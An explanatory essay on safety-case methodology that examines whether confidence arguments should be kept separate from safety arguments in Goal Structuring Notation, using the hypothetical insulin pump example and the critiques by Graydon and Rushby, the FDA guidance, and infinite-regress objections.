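# Should the argument for confidence be kept apart from the argument for safety? Regress, duplication and integrated alternatives

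## The proposal to argue safety and confidence separately

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes the case, and a regulator or an independent assessor reads it before deciding whether to accept the system. In Defence Standard 00-56, Britain's Ministry of Defence asks for a case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Engineers call this kind of argument an assurance case when it concerns security or reliability.

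Evidence in a safety case rarely proves by itself that a system is safe. A clean test report may mean that the software works, but it may also mean that the testers ran the wrong version, that their test cases missed a safety requirement, or that somebody corrupted the results between collection and analysis. Readers therefore want reasons to believe that the system's dangers are under control, and reasons to trust the argument and evidence for that belief. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed putting the reasons for trust in a separate confidence argument, linked to the safety argument. Other engineers have since objected to the split, and some have designed single arguments that also address doubts about the argument and its evidence.

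### Reading a safety argument

Authors of safety cases often draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its definition now stands in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), the work of volunteers in the Safety-Critical Systems Club. Four elements carry most of the weight:

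- A goal (a rectangle) is a claim, a statement that can be true or false.
- A strategy (a parallelogram) describes the reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it.
- A solution (a circle) is a reference to an item of evidence, such as a test report.
- Context (a box with rounded ends) supplies information that fixes how to read a goal or a strategy, such as a definition or a list.

Solid-headed arrows run from a claim down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run sideways to context.

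Hawkins and colleagues introduce the notation with a small diagram. The top goal is "System is acceptably safe to operate", and the strategy for supporting it is "Argument over all hazards". A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, and a hazard list supplies the context. The strategy leads to two goals, "Hazard 1 mitigated" and "Hazard 2 mitigated". The first rests directly on a solution, which is a piece of evidence about that hazard. The second rests on two narrower claims about different pieces of evidence. The diagram therefore argues that the system is acceptably safe because every hazard on the list has been mitigated. An oval marked "A" records the assumption that the list is complete and correct.

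SCSC stress that drawing an argument this way does not make it true. With each arrow, the author asks the reader to accept something that none of the boxes states: that mitigating two hazards is enough to make the system safe, that the hazard list is right, or that the evidence is strong enough to support the claim based on it. A sceptical reader will want reasons for all of these, and the dispute is over where the author should write them.

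### The complaint about single arguments

One old habit was to leave the reasons for confidence unwritten. Mayo, Weaver and Kelly (2006), in *Gaining Confidence in Goal-based Safety Cases*, observed that regulators' confidence depends on matters such as the novelty of the argument, the experience of the people involved and the scale of the system, and that certification often left these implicit. The other habit was to put all the reasons in the safety argument. An author worried about the hazard list in the small diagram might add separate goals stating that competent engineers compiled it, that reviewers approved their method and that the team kept proper minutes. These claims may be true and worth knowing, but they don't describe how a hazard could hurt anyone or what stops it.

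Hawkins and colleagues considered this mixing normal practice at the time, and they blamed it on a test for inclusion that almost anything passes: "Does this have any possible bearing on the safety of the system?" Writers have no clear point at which to stop, so arguments grow until they become what the paper calls "rambling". Writers add material just in case, without explaining its relevance, and readers can no longer trace each element back to a risk.

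The authors also argue that an argument's size causes omissions, because a writer who cannot see the overall structure of a large argument will not notice that a necessary element is missing. Mixing the safety reasoning with the confidence reasoning makes it hard to check whether either is complete, and both end up poorly made. Reviewers then face a large, unfocused argument whose weaknesses are hard to spot.

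This diagnosis comes from experienced practitioners. The paper does not survey safety cases to count how many have these faults, and it does not analyse a real example in detail. It cites Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which criticised the way people were producing safety cases. The review makes it credible that safety cases were in a bad state, but the claim that mixing the two kinds of reasoning was the cause rests on the authors' own judgement.

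### The remedy

Their remedy, which they call an assured safety argument, first sets a stricter rule for what the safety argument may contain. Everything in it must have a direct role in the causal chain to a hazard, so in practice every goal must be a claim about the system, its parts or their properties. "The alarm sounds when the line is blocked" can be a goal, but "The test team followed its procedure" cannot, because it is a claim about people and documents. Test reports and other products of development may appear only as solutions or context, which the author refers to without arguing about them.

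The excluded reasons still have to go somewhere. To place them, the proposal identifies three types of assertion that a safety argument makes without defending.

When an author supports a claim with other claims, the author asserts that the supporting claims are enough. This is called an *asserted inference*. Most steps in a safety case are inductive rather than deductive. Their premises, if true, make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it, so somebody has to explain why they make it probable enough.

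*Asserted context.* An author who cites a hazard list or a table of failure modes asserts that it is appropriate for this system in this application and trustworthy, meaning free from flaws.

An author who cites evidence for a claim makes an *asserted solution*, which is an assertion that the evidence is sufficient to support the claim. For example, if the author cites stress tests to show that a component tolerates the forces it will meet in operation, someone must give reasons for thinking that this type of test can establish such a claim and that the testers followed the procedure faithfully.

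Each assertion corresponds to a link in the diagram, which the author marks with a small, named black rectangle called an assurance claim point (ACP). The name refers the reader to the fragment of the confidence argument that justifies that one assertion. General material meant to raise confidence, such as praise for the company's safety culture, therefore doesn't belong in the confidence argument either, unless it helps justify the assertion at a particular ACP.

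A fragment must convince a sceptical audience of three things. The first is that the assertion is probably true, and the grounds for this will mostly be claims about development work, such as test plans, tools and version control. The second is that the team has identified the assurance deficits, which are the gaps in knowledge that prevent full confidence in the assertion. The third is that the remaining deficits are too small to cause concern.

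The proposal relies heavily on the notion of a deficit, which Hawkins and colleagues liken to a blind spot, a place where nobody has looked. If someone did look, the new evidence might support the assertion or count against it. Their example is source code that must always return a value, but nobody has run the control-flow analysis that would reveal an infinite loop. The team can't conclude from this gap that there is a loop, but they know where one could be, which gives some direction to an otherwise unbounded search for counter-evidence.

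The paper allows a team to accept a deficit if counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, or if the safety argument is insensitive to the gap because other evidence covers the same point. Otherwise, the team can change the system's design, restrict its use, add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or gather more evidence for the confidence argument. Because no team can close every gap, the paper recommends only that the effort spent on a deficit reflect its risk. It treats this as a matter for expert judgement and leaves quantifying confidence to others.

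The fragments together form one overall confidence argument. Its author should explain how strength in one part of the safety argument makes up for a shortfall in another, and should check whether lines of evidence that look separate share a common weakness. The paper also concedes that defending every assertion in a large safety argument may be impractical, and that the team may have to choose those that matter most to reducing risk. The confidence argument would then deliberately not cover some links, and its readers would depend on the judgment of whoever made the selection.

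### The insulin pump

The paper's worked example, a hypothetical insulin pump, has become a stock illustration of the method and is the running example here. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The strategy is to argue over five credible hazards to the patient: hypoglycaemia (too little blood sugar, which an insulin overdose can cause), hyperglycaemia (too much blood sugar), electric shock, infection, and an allergic reaction to the pump's materials. Each hazard has a goal stating that its risk is adequately mitigated. These claims have four items of context, and the top level of the argument has five ACPs, one on the inference and four on context.

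| ACP | Where it sits | What its confidence fragment must justify |
|---|---|---|
| ACP.S1 | The step from the five hazard claims to the top claim | Mitigating the credible hazards is enough to make the pump adequately safe |
| ACP.A1 | The pump's design documentation | The documents describe the pump accurately |
| ACP.A2 | The list of credible hazards | The list is complete and correct |
| ACP.A3 | The details of patient types and places of use | The details are accurate |
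| ACP.A4 | The definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use" | The definitions suit the way people will really use the pump |

Hawkins and colleagues work out part of the fragment for ACP.A1. One deficit in the trustworthiness of the design documents is that a commercial word processor might have corrupted them. They accept this deficit on both of their grounds, because there are no field reports of such defects and testing the finished pump would expose an error in the documents anyway. A deficit in appropriateness is that a patient might have altered the pump, so that accurate documents would describe a device that no longer exists. They reply that patients are generally responsible, that nobody has reported tampering, and that the pump's internal checks would very probably reveal it. The last reply is a claim about what the pump does, although it is part of the confidence argument.

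At the next level down, the argument that the risk of hypoglycaemia is under control divides the danger of excess insulin by delivery mode: the steady background infusion, the larger dose (or bolus) at meals or for correction, and the priming of the pump. It then divides the bolus doses into those that the patient commanded and those that the patient did not. This partial expansion of a single hazard adds five more ACPs. One is attached to the definition of a commanded infusion as one that occurs at the time and in the amount that the patient requested. Some pumps accept instructions over Bluetooth, and the definition may leave unclear whether a dose that an attacker triggers by radio counts as commanded. An author thinking only about pump mechanics could easily miss that question, and the ACP gives a reason to ask it.

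### Claimed benefits and official uptake

Hawkins and colleagues expect the separation to give developers clearer direction on what each argument needs and to direct reviewers' attention to the weakly supported places. Certifying officials would have two distinct top claims to assess, one about safety and one about confidence. The only evidence offered is one sentence in the conclusions, which says that the authors' "preliminary experience" confirmed the expected benefits of arguments that are clearer and easier to understand, and a smaller core safety argument. They name no project and give no measurements. The smaller core also follows almost directly from the method, which moves material out of the safety argument. They do not claim that the two arguments together are shorter than the one they replace.

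SCSC nevertheless made the ACP a standard extension of GSN in 2021, with the requirement that every ACP should have a confidence argument. It reprints the insulin pump argument but gives each item of context two ACPs, one for whether the document is trustworthy and one for whether its link to the argument is appropriate. The top level of the argument therefore has nine ACPs instead of five.

The best-known official endorsement comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it is narrower than its reputation suggests. Infusion pumps, which deliver fluids such as drugs or nutrients into a patient, had a record of software errors, failed alarms, and doses that were too large or too small. FDA (2014) presented safety assurance cases as one way to make the pumps safer. The recommendation is in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (FDA, 2014), guidance for manufacturers who want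 to show that a new or modified pump is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The guidance covers insulin pumps. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, cite it as official support for submitting a separate confidence argument.

The FDA's wording is more limited. It recommends "a separate argument structure" to demonstrate that the hazard analysis is complete, and adds that people often call this a confidence case. In the pump example, that covers ACP.A2 (the hazard list) and little else. But the agency advises that the argument linking evidence to a claim should itself address confidence in the sufficiency of that evidence. Manufacturers may also put their reasons for choosing acceptance criteria directly into the safety case. The result is a mixed layout in which only the argument about the hazard analysis is separate. The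 agency says that its recommendations come from its experience of reviewing safety cases, which suggests that its reviewers found the separate argument useful, but it publishes no comparison with other layouts. It lists the 2011 paper among its further reading.

The guidance is still in force. FDA listed it as final in September 2026, though the agency describes all such documents as recommendations that create no legal duty. A cover note refers manufacturers to newer guidance from June 2023 on documenting software but does not change the advice on safety cases. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the work plan of its device centre, lists no revision of the infusion pump guidance.

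### Three objections

Critics of the separate layout make three objections. First, nobody can cleanly separate claims about safety from claims about confidence, and the classification of context is the most disputed. Second, a confidence argument also has inferences, context and evidence, so it needs a confidence argument for the same reasons the safety argument did, and so on without end. Third, the split creates more material to write, review and update, without providing any insight that a single argument could not.

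## Can safety claims and confidence claims be told apart?

According to the first objection, the separate layout takes premises out of the safety argument and puts them where a reader of that argument will not see them. The reasoning is short:

1. If the falsity of a statement would remove the support for the safety claim, the statement is a premise of the safety argument.
2. Many statements that authors place in the confidence argument are of this kind.
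3. Someone who reads only the safety argument therefore misses some of its premises.

"The hazard list is complete" is a good test case. The insulin pump argument covers five credible hazards, with a claim that the design adequately mitigates each one. Suppose the battery can also overheat and burn the patient, but nobody listed this hazard. All five claims may be true, with faultless evidence, and the pump may still injure people. The pump may also be safe, if the battery happens to have a good thermal cut-out. But the argument no longer gives a reason to think so, because inferring that the pump is safe from the five mitigated hazards depends on the list being complete.

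Hawkins and colleagues do not dispute this dependence. They write that omitting a hazard might invalidate the safety claim, and they give similar warnings about the design documents, the details of patients and places of use, and the definitions. So by their own account, the safety claim depends on what all four context ACPs at the top of the pump argument are meant to justify. They also move one assumption, that the list of hazards is complete and correct, when they redraw their two-hazard diagram with ACPs. The first version records this assumption in an oval. In the second, the oval is gone and a black rectangle sits on the link to the hazard list.

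John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, gives a reason to treat assumptions as premises. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), he points out that a claim needs everything beneath it to be true, including assumptions, so assumptions differ little from other supporting claims. The difference is that some assumptions must hold before a claim even makes sense. For example, "x divided by y is greater than 3" makes no sense if y is zero.

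The problem also arises with lists other than hazard lists. In Rushby's example, engineers show that an aircraft component is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two, which shows the component is safe overall only if it has no other modes. The pump argument is similarly divided into three delivery modes, and Hawkins and colleagues add an ACP for the completeness of that list too. They suggest that the split between commanded and uncommanded doses might be complete by definition, since every dose is one or the other.

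### Premises, warrants and statements about evidence

The first step of the objection counts too many statements as premises of the safety argument. If the testers ran the wrong version of the software, their report no longer supports the claim that cites it. By the test in step 1, "the testers ran the right version" is therefore a premise, and so are countless statements about tools, staff and filing. Moving them all back into the safety argument would recreate the rambling single argument that the 2011 method was meant to replace, so the objection needs a narrower definition of a premise.

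The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work on argument strongly influenced the early development of GSN, offers some of the vocabulary. He distinguished the data that a person starts from, the claim that the person draws from them, and the warrant, which is the rule that licenses the step from data to claim. Applied to the pump, and with statements about evidence added, this gives three roles:

| Role | Example | What follows if it is false |
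|---|---|---|
| Premise | The design adequately mitigates the risk of hypoglycaemia | The pump has a danger that nobody has dealt with |
| Warrant | A pump is adequately safe if its design mitigates every credible hazard | The pump may be just as described and still not be safe enough |
| Statement about evidence | The testers ran the released version of the software | The pump is unchanged, but there is one reason fewer to trust it |

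Statements about evidence belong in a confidence argument because they concern the grounds for belief. Discovering that one of them is false does not make a patient wearing the pump any less safe. Distinguishing these statements from premises and warrants makes the objection more precise and harder to answer. The objection is now that the separate layout puts some premises and warrants in the confidence argument along with the statements about evidence.

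The claim that the hazard list is complete is hard to classify because it can be stated in three ways. "The pump has no credible hazards besides these five" is about the pump and looks like a premise. "Arguing over this list covers every credible hazard" justifies the strategy and looks like a warrant. "The hazard analysis missed nothing" is about a piece of engineering work and looks like a statement about evidence. The same fact makes all three true, so the wording doesn't show where the claim belongs. A better test is what follows if the claim is false. In all three versions, the pump then has a hazard that the safety argument does not address, so completeness belongs with the premises and warrants.

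An author can also turn a warrant into a premise by writing it as an "if … then" statement, but Lewis Carroll showed that someone who insists on doing this for every warrant never reaches the conclusion.

### The claims inside a reference to a document

Graydon, who co-wrote the 2011 proposal, gives the most careful version of the objection. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument Confidence* (Graydon, 2014) examines what an author asserts by attaching a context element to a goal. In an example from the GSN standard, the goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate, and the context is "Control System Definition". The author might be claiming that the system in operation matches the definition. This can be false, so somebody has to check it. The author might only be identifying the system under discussion, which is a clarification and neither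 true nor false. Or the author might be pointing to a document where readers can find details, in which case the effect on the argument is unclear, because readers could look up anything.

The GSN standard appears to rule out reading context as a claim. It forbids using context for information meant to support a claim's validity. Its example is a goal stating that a system fails less than once in a million years. The system's fault tree should not be attached to this goal as context, because it is evidence and belongs in a solution. Nor should the statement "System has no common mode failures", because it is an assumption.

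An ACP on a context element, however, calls for reasons to believe that the context is appropriate and trustworthy. Nobody can give reasons for something that asserts nothing, so the context must be making claims after all. Graydon observes that the 2011 paper has no testable definition of either word, and he reconstructs from its examples what an author seems to assert:

- *Acceptable instantiation.* The item is the kind of thing that its name ordinarily implies. A "list of credible hazards" must be a list of this pump's hazards, and not those of some other device.
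- *Fitness for role.* The item has every property that the part of the argument relying on it needs. The list must be complete and correct, or the step from the five hazard claims fails.

A context element applies to everything below the point where the author attaches it, so every step in that part of the argument can use these unwritten claims. Graydon calls them implicit premises and, in Toulmin's terms, warrants.

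He also considers whether they might only be preconditions for judging the argument, like clarity. An argument has to be clear before anyone can assess it, but "this argument is clear" is not one of its premises. He answers that completeness is different because the conclusion depends on it. The pump's safety argument has no goal or justification stating that the list is complete. Ordinary safety arguments do include such support for similar steps, and one example is in a pattern that Hawkins himself published. The pump argument's step therefore works only if attaching the list supplies the missing premise.

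Graydon concludes that the two uses of context contradict each other and describes how this could do harm. In his example, several people each review part of a large argument. Reviewer A's part is where the author has attached the hazard list as context. A takes the context as an explanation of what "hazard list" means and sees nothing to check. Reviewer B's part is further down and relies on the list. B takes the context as a claim that the list is the right one and fit for its purpose, and assumes that A has checked this. Neither of them checks the list, so the system may go into service with a significant hazard that nobody has addressed.

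The story is invented, and Graydon cites no accident or review in which it happened. It also involves no ACP. A black rectangle on the link to the hazard list would have shown A that an assertion was being made there and where to find its defence. The danger is greater where the mark is missing, and the 2011 proposal lets a team leave some assertions in a large argument without confidence fragments. A reviewer who finds no mark cannot tell whether the author considered the assertion safe to leave undefended or overlooked it.

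### Graydon's repair

Graydon proposes that context should only explain terms, and that anything that can be false should go elsewhere. Every context element would have the form "X: Y", where X is a phrase in the argument and Y is its explanation, with a reference to a document if necessary. Readers should judge the argument as if each phrase had been replaced by its explanation. An author may not give one term two explanations in the same part of the argument or use a term to explain itself, and should avoid terms whose everyday meaning would mislead.

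He then uses these rules to rebuild the top of the pump argument. "Insulin pump" now means the device that the design document describes, as shipped to wholesalers. "Routine use" means use according to the user's guide to treat the conditions listed in treatment guidelines. He inserts a new goal, G2, below the top claim: all credible hazards are adequately managed. Six goals support it. Five are the familiar ones about hypoglycaemia, hyperglycaemia, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction. The sixth, G8, is about the document that lists the hazards, and reads "Hazard log contains all credible hazards".

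This makes the reasoning easier to follow. If the log contains every credible hazard, and every hazard in the log is adequately managed, then all credible hazards are adequately managed. That step is almost deductive. The uncertain step is the one above it, from managing hazards to being safe, and it is now separate, so a reviewer can find it. Like any other goal, G8 needs its own evidence, which now serves the purpose of the confidence fragment at ACP.A2. One small premise remains unstated, that the five hazard goals match the log. Graydon sees no reason to make the author write a confidence fragment for it, because reviewers will obviously compare the two.

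His version of the confidence argument removes only the ACPs on definitions. It keeps those on inferences and evidence, and authors may still argue for any assumptions, justifications or goals from elsewhere that they attach as context, because these can be false.

The repair works well for the hazard list but less well for some of the other context. Hawkins and colleagues worried that a patient might alter the pump, or that a hospital might use it in an unplanned way. Graydon's definitions include only the pump as shipped and routine use, so the top claim doesn't cover either case. Nothing in the argument is false, but a regulator would still want to know whether patients really use the pump as shipped and as the guide describes. Graydon's scheme allows an author to state this as a goal or an assumption, but the author has to think of it, whereas an ACP on the definition would have prompted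 the author to consider it. Graydon does ask reviewers to look for terms with more than one meaning. That check might catch the uncertainty about whether a dose triggered by a Bluetooth attacker counts as "commanded", but it would not catch a definition that is clear but too narrow.

Graydon accepts that his rules may make diagrams wordier. He checked the rules against the uses of context he found in published examples and his own experience. He found no unmet needs, but notes that very few examples have been published.

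The GSN community did not adopt the restriction. In the 2021 standard, SCSC still forbid context that supports a claim, but they also write that a contextual statement "makes an assertion in the argument structure", and they keep ACPs on context. Each item of context now has two ACPs, one on the element itself for trustworthiness and one on its link to the goal for appropriateness. This tells an author more precisely what to defend, but the contradiction that Graydon described remains. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), published three months after the standard, has a chapter on separating risk, confidence and conformance. The conformance argument, a later addition to the scheme, records how the developers interpreted and followed the relevant standards.

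### Rushby's verdict

Rushby accepts Graydon's account of context and takes the criticism further. If context only explains terms, he sees no purpose in attaching an ACP to it, because a definition just gives a term's meaning and so cannot be right or wrong. He would also remove context elements from the diagrams, where they take up a lot of room, and hyperlink to the definitions instead.

He also rejects ACPs on inferences. In his view, the justification, an element that GSN authors can attach to a strategy, should explain why the supporting claims are enough. He considers it a mistake to confuse a justification, which supplies a warrant, with a claim, which states that something is the case. He accepts only the ACPs on evidence, because several items of evidence for one claim add up, each making the claim more or less credible, and a statement about the quality of a test can be added to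 them. He says nobody can give confidence claims a clear logical meaning anywhere else in the argument.

| ACP placed on | Hawkins and colleagues | Graydon | Rushby |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inference | Keep | Keep, unless the step leaves no real doubt | Drop; use a justification |
| Context | Keep | Drop for definitions; keep for attached assumptions, justifications and goals | Drop |
| Evidence | Keep | Keep | Keep |

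Rushby agrees with the 2011 paper that confidence claims should stay out of the general goal structure, but he disagrees about how many of the statements in its confidence argument are confidence claims. His report began as part of a NASA study written with colleagues at Boeing, and he says this version reflects his personal opinions, so it is best read as one expert's judgement about logic and not as a finding from practice.

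Rushby's point about definitions is sound, but it has the same weakness as Graydon's repair, because a definition that cannot be false can still be the wrong one for the decision at hand. His point about warrants is more open to challenge. "A pump is adequately safe if its design mitigates every credible hazard" is a rule, but a reader can doubt it and ask for reasons. SCSC's mapping of GSN onto the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a common format for exchanging assurance cases between software tools, also treats a justification as a type of claim, marked "axiomatic", and an assumption as a claim marked "assumed". This does not settle the logical question, but it does show that the people who maintain GSN do not see the sharp difference that Rushby sees.

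The basic rules of GSN also create a practical difficulty, because they allow evidence and further claims to support a goal but not a justification, which is only a sentence in an oval. A sentence may be enough to justify arguing over hazards, a strategy so widely accepted that Hawkins and colleagues expect its confidence fragment to be simple to write. A contested inference needs more, because the author has to explain what could go wrong with the step and why the remaining doubt is tolerable. SCSC warn that authors sometimes make a similar mistake by putting a claim in the text of a strategy, where the goals below cannot properly support it and it remains undeveloped and unacknowledged. An author who followed Rushby's advice would need a way to support a justification, such as replacing it with a goal from another part of the case, which Graydon allows. Assurance 2.0 instead attaches a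 side-claim to the reasoning step.

### Trying the causal-chain rule on harder cases

Hawkins and colleagues allow a claim into the safety argument only if it plays a direct role in the causal chain to a hazard and is about the system. Rushby finds the focus on hazards too specific, since there are other ways to argue for safety. Even in arguments about hazards, a claim can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

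Suppose a word processor corrupts the design document by changing the pump's maximum dose from 10 units to 100. If only the people writing the safety case read the damaged copy, they may describe the pump wrongly, but the error doesn't reach a patient. If the programmers take the limit from the same copy, the pump will allow a dangerous overdose, and the error becomes part of the causal chain to hypoglycaemia. The requirement about subject matter excludes "The document is uncorrupted" from the safety argument in both situations, because it is a statement about a document. Under the requirement about causes, whether the statement belongs there depends on who used the damaged copy. Hawkins and colleagues accept the doubt about corruption partly because testing the finished pump would expose an error. But testing would miss the error if the testers also took the expected limit from the damaged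 copy, because a pump that allowed 100 units would then pass.

In that last situation the document has become a faulty test oracle. An oracle is whatever decides whether a test result is correct, such as a table of expected doses, and the 2011 paper lists a faulty one among the reasons why testing may fail to support a claim. The rule gives a reasonable answer here. The oracle does not deliver insulin, and the fault was in the pump before anyone tested it, so the statement that the oracle is sound belongs with the statements about evidence. But a sound oracle would have revealed the fault and the team could have repaired it, so the faulty oracle plays some part in any resulting injury. The word "direct" has to exclude that part, or the rule would let everything about testing into the safety argument, and the authors do not define the word.

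An unqualified tool is one that nobody has shown to be dependable enough for its job, though it may work perfectly. SCSC point to a useful distinction in DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, between tools whose output becomes part of the delivered product and tools that only assist development. A program that measures how much of the code the tests have exercised only assists development. If it is wrong, the team will overestimate its tests, and the claim that it works can go in the confidence argument. A compiler, which turns source code into the code that runs in the pump, can introduce a fault that appears nowhere in the source. A compiler error can therefore directly cause harm, but "the compiler is dependable" is a claim about a tool and not about the pump, so the two requirements classify it in opposite ways.

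An author can get round this by rewording the claim. "The code running in the pump behaves as its source code specifies" is about the pump, so it can be a goal, and the compiler's record can support it. The hazard list can be reworded in the same way. Graydon's G8 is, strictly, a claim about a log, which the 2011 rule would exclude, but "the pump has no credible hazards besides these five" is a claim about the pump and would be allowed. If rewording can turn a confidence claim into a safety claim, the rule does not separate two kinds of fact, and two competent authors who follow it may put the same doubt in different places.

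### What a blurred line can still do

A defender of separation can accept all of this and reply that writers rarely need a sharp distinction. Someone deciding where to put "the test team followed its procedure" doesn't have to settle the status of compilers first. The rule works if it keeps most of the material about minutes, staff qualifications and version control out of the argument about hazards, even if a few statements could belong in either argument.

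This reply is persuasive for statements about evidence, where Hawkins and colleagues, Graydon and Rushby all keep the ACPs. Rushby's example is the section of DO-178C on reviewing a program's high-level requirements, whose purpose he takes to be showing that they correctly represent the system requirements. Two of its objectives address this directly, by requiring that everything in the system requirements appear correctly in the software requirements and that the software requirements contain nothing extra. He suggests that some of the other five, such as the objective that requirements be verifiable, serve to raise confidence. An unverifiable requirement may still be right, but a reviewer has less reason to believe that anyone was able to compare it properly with the system requirements. An author can move a statement such as "the requirements are verifiable" to a confidence argument without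 removing any claim about the aircraft from the safety argument.

Defenders can also answer the charge of hiding premises, at least where the ACPs are all in place. An ACP on the hazard list shows the reader that the argument depends on something at that point and where to find the reasons for it. Those reasons are a step further away, but not hidden. This answer fails for any assertion the team has chosen not to cover, and for anyone who receives the safety argument without the confidence argument.

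The reply does not cover the claims that the hazard list and the delivery modes are complete, or that the running code matches its source. If one of these is false, something is wrong with the pump or with the account of its dangers, and misfiling it does more harm than misfiling a statement about evidence. A needless sentence about test procedure makes the safety argument longer, whereas a missing sentence about completeness may leave two reviewers each believing that the other has checked the list. An author who cannot decide where such a claim belongs is therefore better off writing it as a goal in the safety argument, as Graydon did with G8.

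## Does a confidence argument need a confidence argument of its own?

Even if authors sorted every claim correctly, so that the confidence argument contained only reasons to trust the safety argument, those reasons would still form an argument, and its inferences could be weak or its evidence wrong. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the confidence argument as "an additional layer of argumentation". If readers need that layer before they can trust the safety argument, they seem to need a third layer before they can trust the second.

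### The regress, step by step

Written out in full, the objection has four premises:

1. Every assertion that a safety case relies on needs support, and the support must be an argument.
2. A confidence argument relies on assertions about inferences, context and evidence, just as a safety argument does.
3. An argument cannot support its own assertions, either directly or through another argument that depends on it.
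4. No level is exempt. Whatever holds for the safety argument also holds for the confidence argument, for the argument about that one, and so on.

Every confidence argument therefore needs a confidence argument of its own. Nobody can write infinitely many arguments, so no safety case could meet the requirement in premise 1.

This version is a reconstruction, mostly from material in Hawkins and colleagues, who never ask whether their confidence argument needs one of its own. Rushby bases his case against most ACPs on the difference between a warrant and a claim, not on an endless series of confidence arguments. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) lets a small confidence argument justify the link between two claims, but does not discuss what would justify the links inside that argument.

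Premise 1 is close to the reason Hawkins and colleagues give for having a confidence argument. They write that nobody will believe an argument whose assertions the author cannot justify, and that a comprehensive confidence argument would cover every assertion in the safety argument.

Their template for defending an inference is good evidence for premise 2. In it, the author argues that the remaining assurance deficits are acceptable by addressing each identified deficit in turn, with a list of them as context. The top of the pump's safety argument has the same structure, with hazards in place of deficits. A deficit missing from the list would undermine the confidence fragment just as a missing hazard would undermine the safety argument, but the template has no ACP on the list of deficits.

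Instead, the template includes the completeness of that list as an ordinary claim, as Graydon did for the hazard list in his version of the pump argument. Hawkins and colleagues therefore use a single confidence argument that also covers doubts about its own lists, the kind of layout they advise against for safety arguments.

Hardly anyone would accept the conclusion of the regress, because it would rule out every argument, including those in a single-argument safety case. Critics of the separate layout need only the weaker point that the reasons for adding one confidence argument seem to be equally good reasons for adding another. A defender then has to explain why there should be exactly one. The explanation may differ for inferences and for evidence, because the regress works differently in each.

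### The licence to infer

The classic puzzle about inference comes from Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, which uses an example from Euclid. Statement A is that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Statement B is that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but refuses to accept Z, because it has not yet accepted C, that Z must be true if A and B are. Achilles persuades it to grant C and writes this in his notebook as a further premise. The Tortoise then points out that it has not accepted D, that Z must be true if A, B and C are. Months later Achilles is still writing, and by the Tortoise's count he has reached a thousand and one steps.

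Achilles fails because he answers every question with a new premise. A premise is something to reason from, so however many he collects, he still has to draw the conclusion.

The pump argument has a similar gap between its five hazard claims and its top claim. An author could fill the gap with the premise "If the design adequately mitigates the five hazards, the pump is adequately safe." Unlike Carroll's C, which must be true because A and B already guarantee that the two sides are equal, this premise could be false, since the list of hazards may be incomplete. Writing it down lets reviewers examine it.

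Repeating the move gains nothing. The next premise would be "If the design mitigates the five hazards, and if mitigating them makes the pump adequately safe, then the pump is adequately safe." This cannot be false, and a regulator who asked for an argument for it would not be raising a doubt about the pump. For inferences, then, only the first step in the series is useful. After that step, all the real doubt is in the premise it added, that mitigating the five hazards makes the pump adequately safe. That premise needs ordinary grounds, such as experience with other devices that engineers assessed hazard by hazard.

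Philosophers disagree about whether people who argue make any claim about their own inferences. Plumer (2018), in *Informal Logic's Infinite Regress*, argues that they do not. He thinks theorists of everyday argument keep starting Carroll's regress by accident when they write a standard for judging arguments into the argument as a premise. For example, one standard is that the premises should be sufficient for the conclusion. If an argument were incomplete without a premise stating that its other premises are sufficient, it would also need a premise stating that the enlarged set is sufficient, and so on. In his view, someone who says "so" or "therefore" draws a conclusion without also claiming that it can be drawn.

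This contradicts the 2011 proposal, which treats every such step as an asserted inference. If Plumer is right, premise 2 of the regress is false for inferences, because no one asserts them. Botting (2021) replies that Plumer's position is confused and rejects an accepted commonplace. A safety engineer does not have to wait for this dispute to be settled. Once a regulator asks why mitigating five hazards is enough, the engineer's answer is a claim that can be wrong.

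One part of Plumer's account favours the separate layout. He holds that a standard for judging an argument is outside that argument, and that an argument gains nothing by affirming its own quality. A fragment written for ACP.S1, the claim point on the step from the five hazards to the top claim, is outside the safety argument. An assessor can judge whether the fragment is sufficient by applying the same standard to it, without writing that judgement down as a third argument.

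Herd and colleagues avoid Carroll's series in a different way. They attach the warrant to the link as a set of numbers instead of adding it to the premises. The numbers form two opinions, one on how far to believe the conclusion if the premise is true and one on how far to believe it if the premise is false. Each opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In their example, every link has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when the premise is true.

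One source for the numbers is counting cases. If *r* cases are favourable and *s* are unfavourable, then with the usual settings belief is *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2) and uncertainty is 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2). A belief of 0.95 with no disbelief therefore corresponds to 38 favourable cases and no unfavourable ones. A manufacturer might have 38 comparable records for a type of component test, but probably not for the step from mitigated hazards to a safe pump. Where there are no counts, Herd and colleagues use expert judgement. The series then ends with a number that an expert supplies, and a reader can still ask why the expert chose it.

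### Trusting the evidence

A reader can ask for reasons to trust a test report, and then for reasons to trust those reasons. This regress differs from the Tortoise's because each answer can tell the reader something new. The first answer might be that the testers ran the released version, the second that the build system stamps every release with a number, and the third that an auditor compared the numbers.

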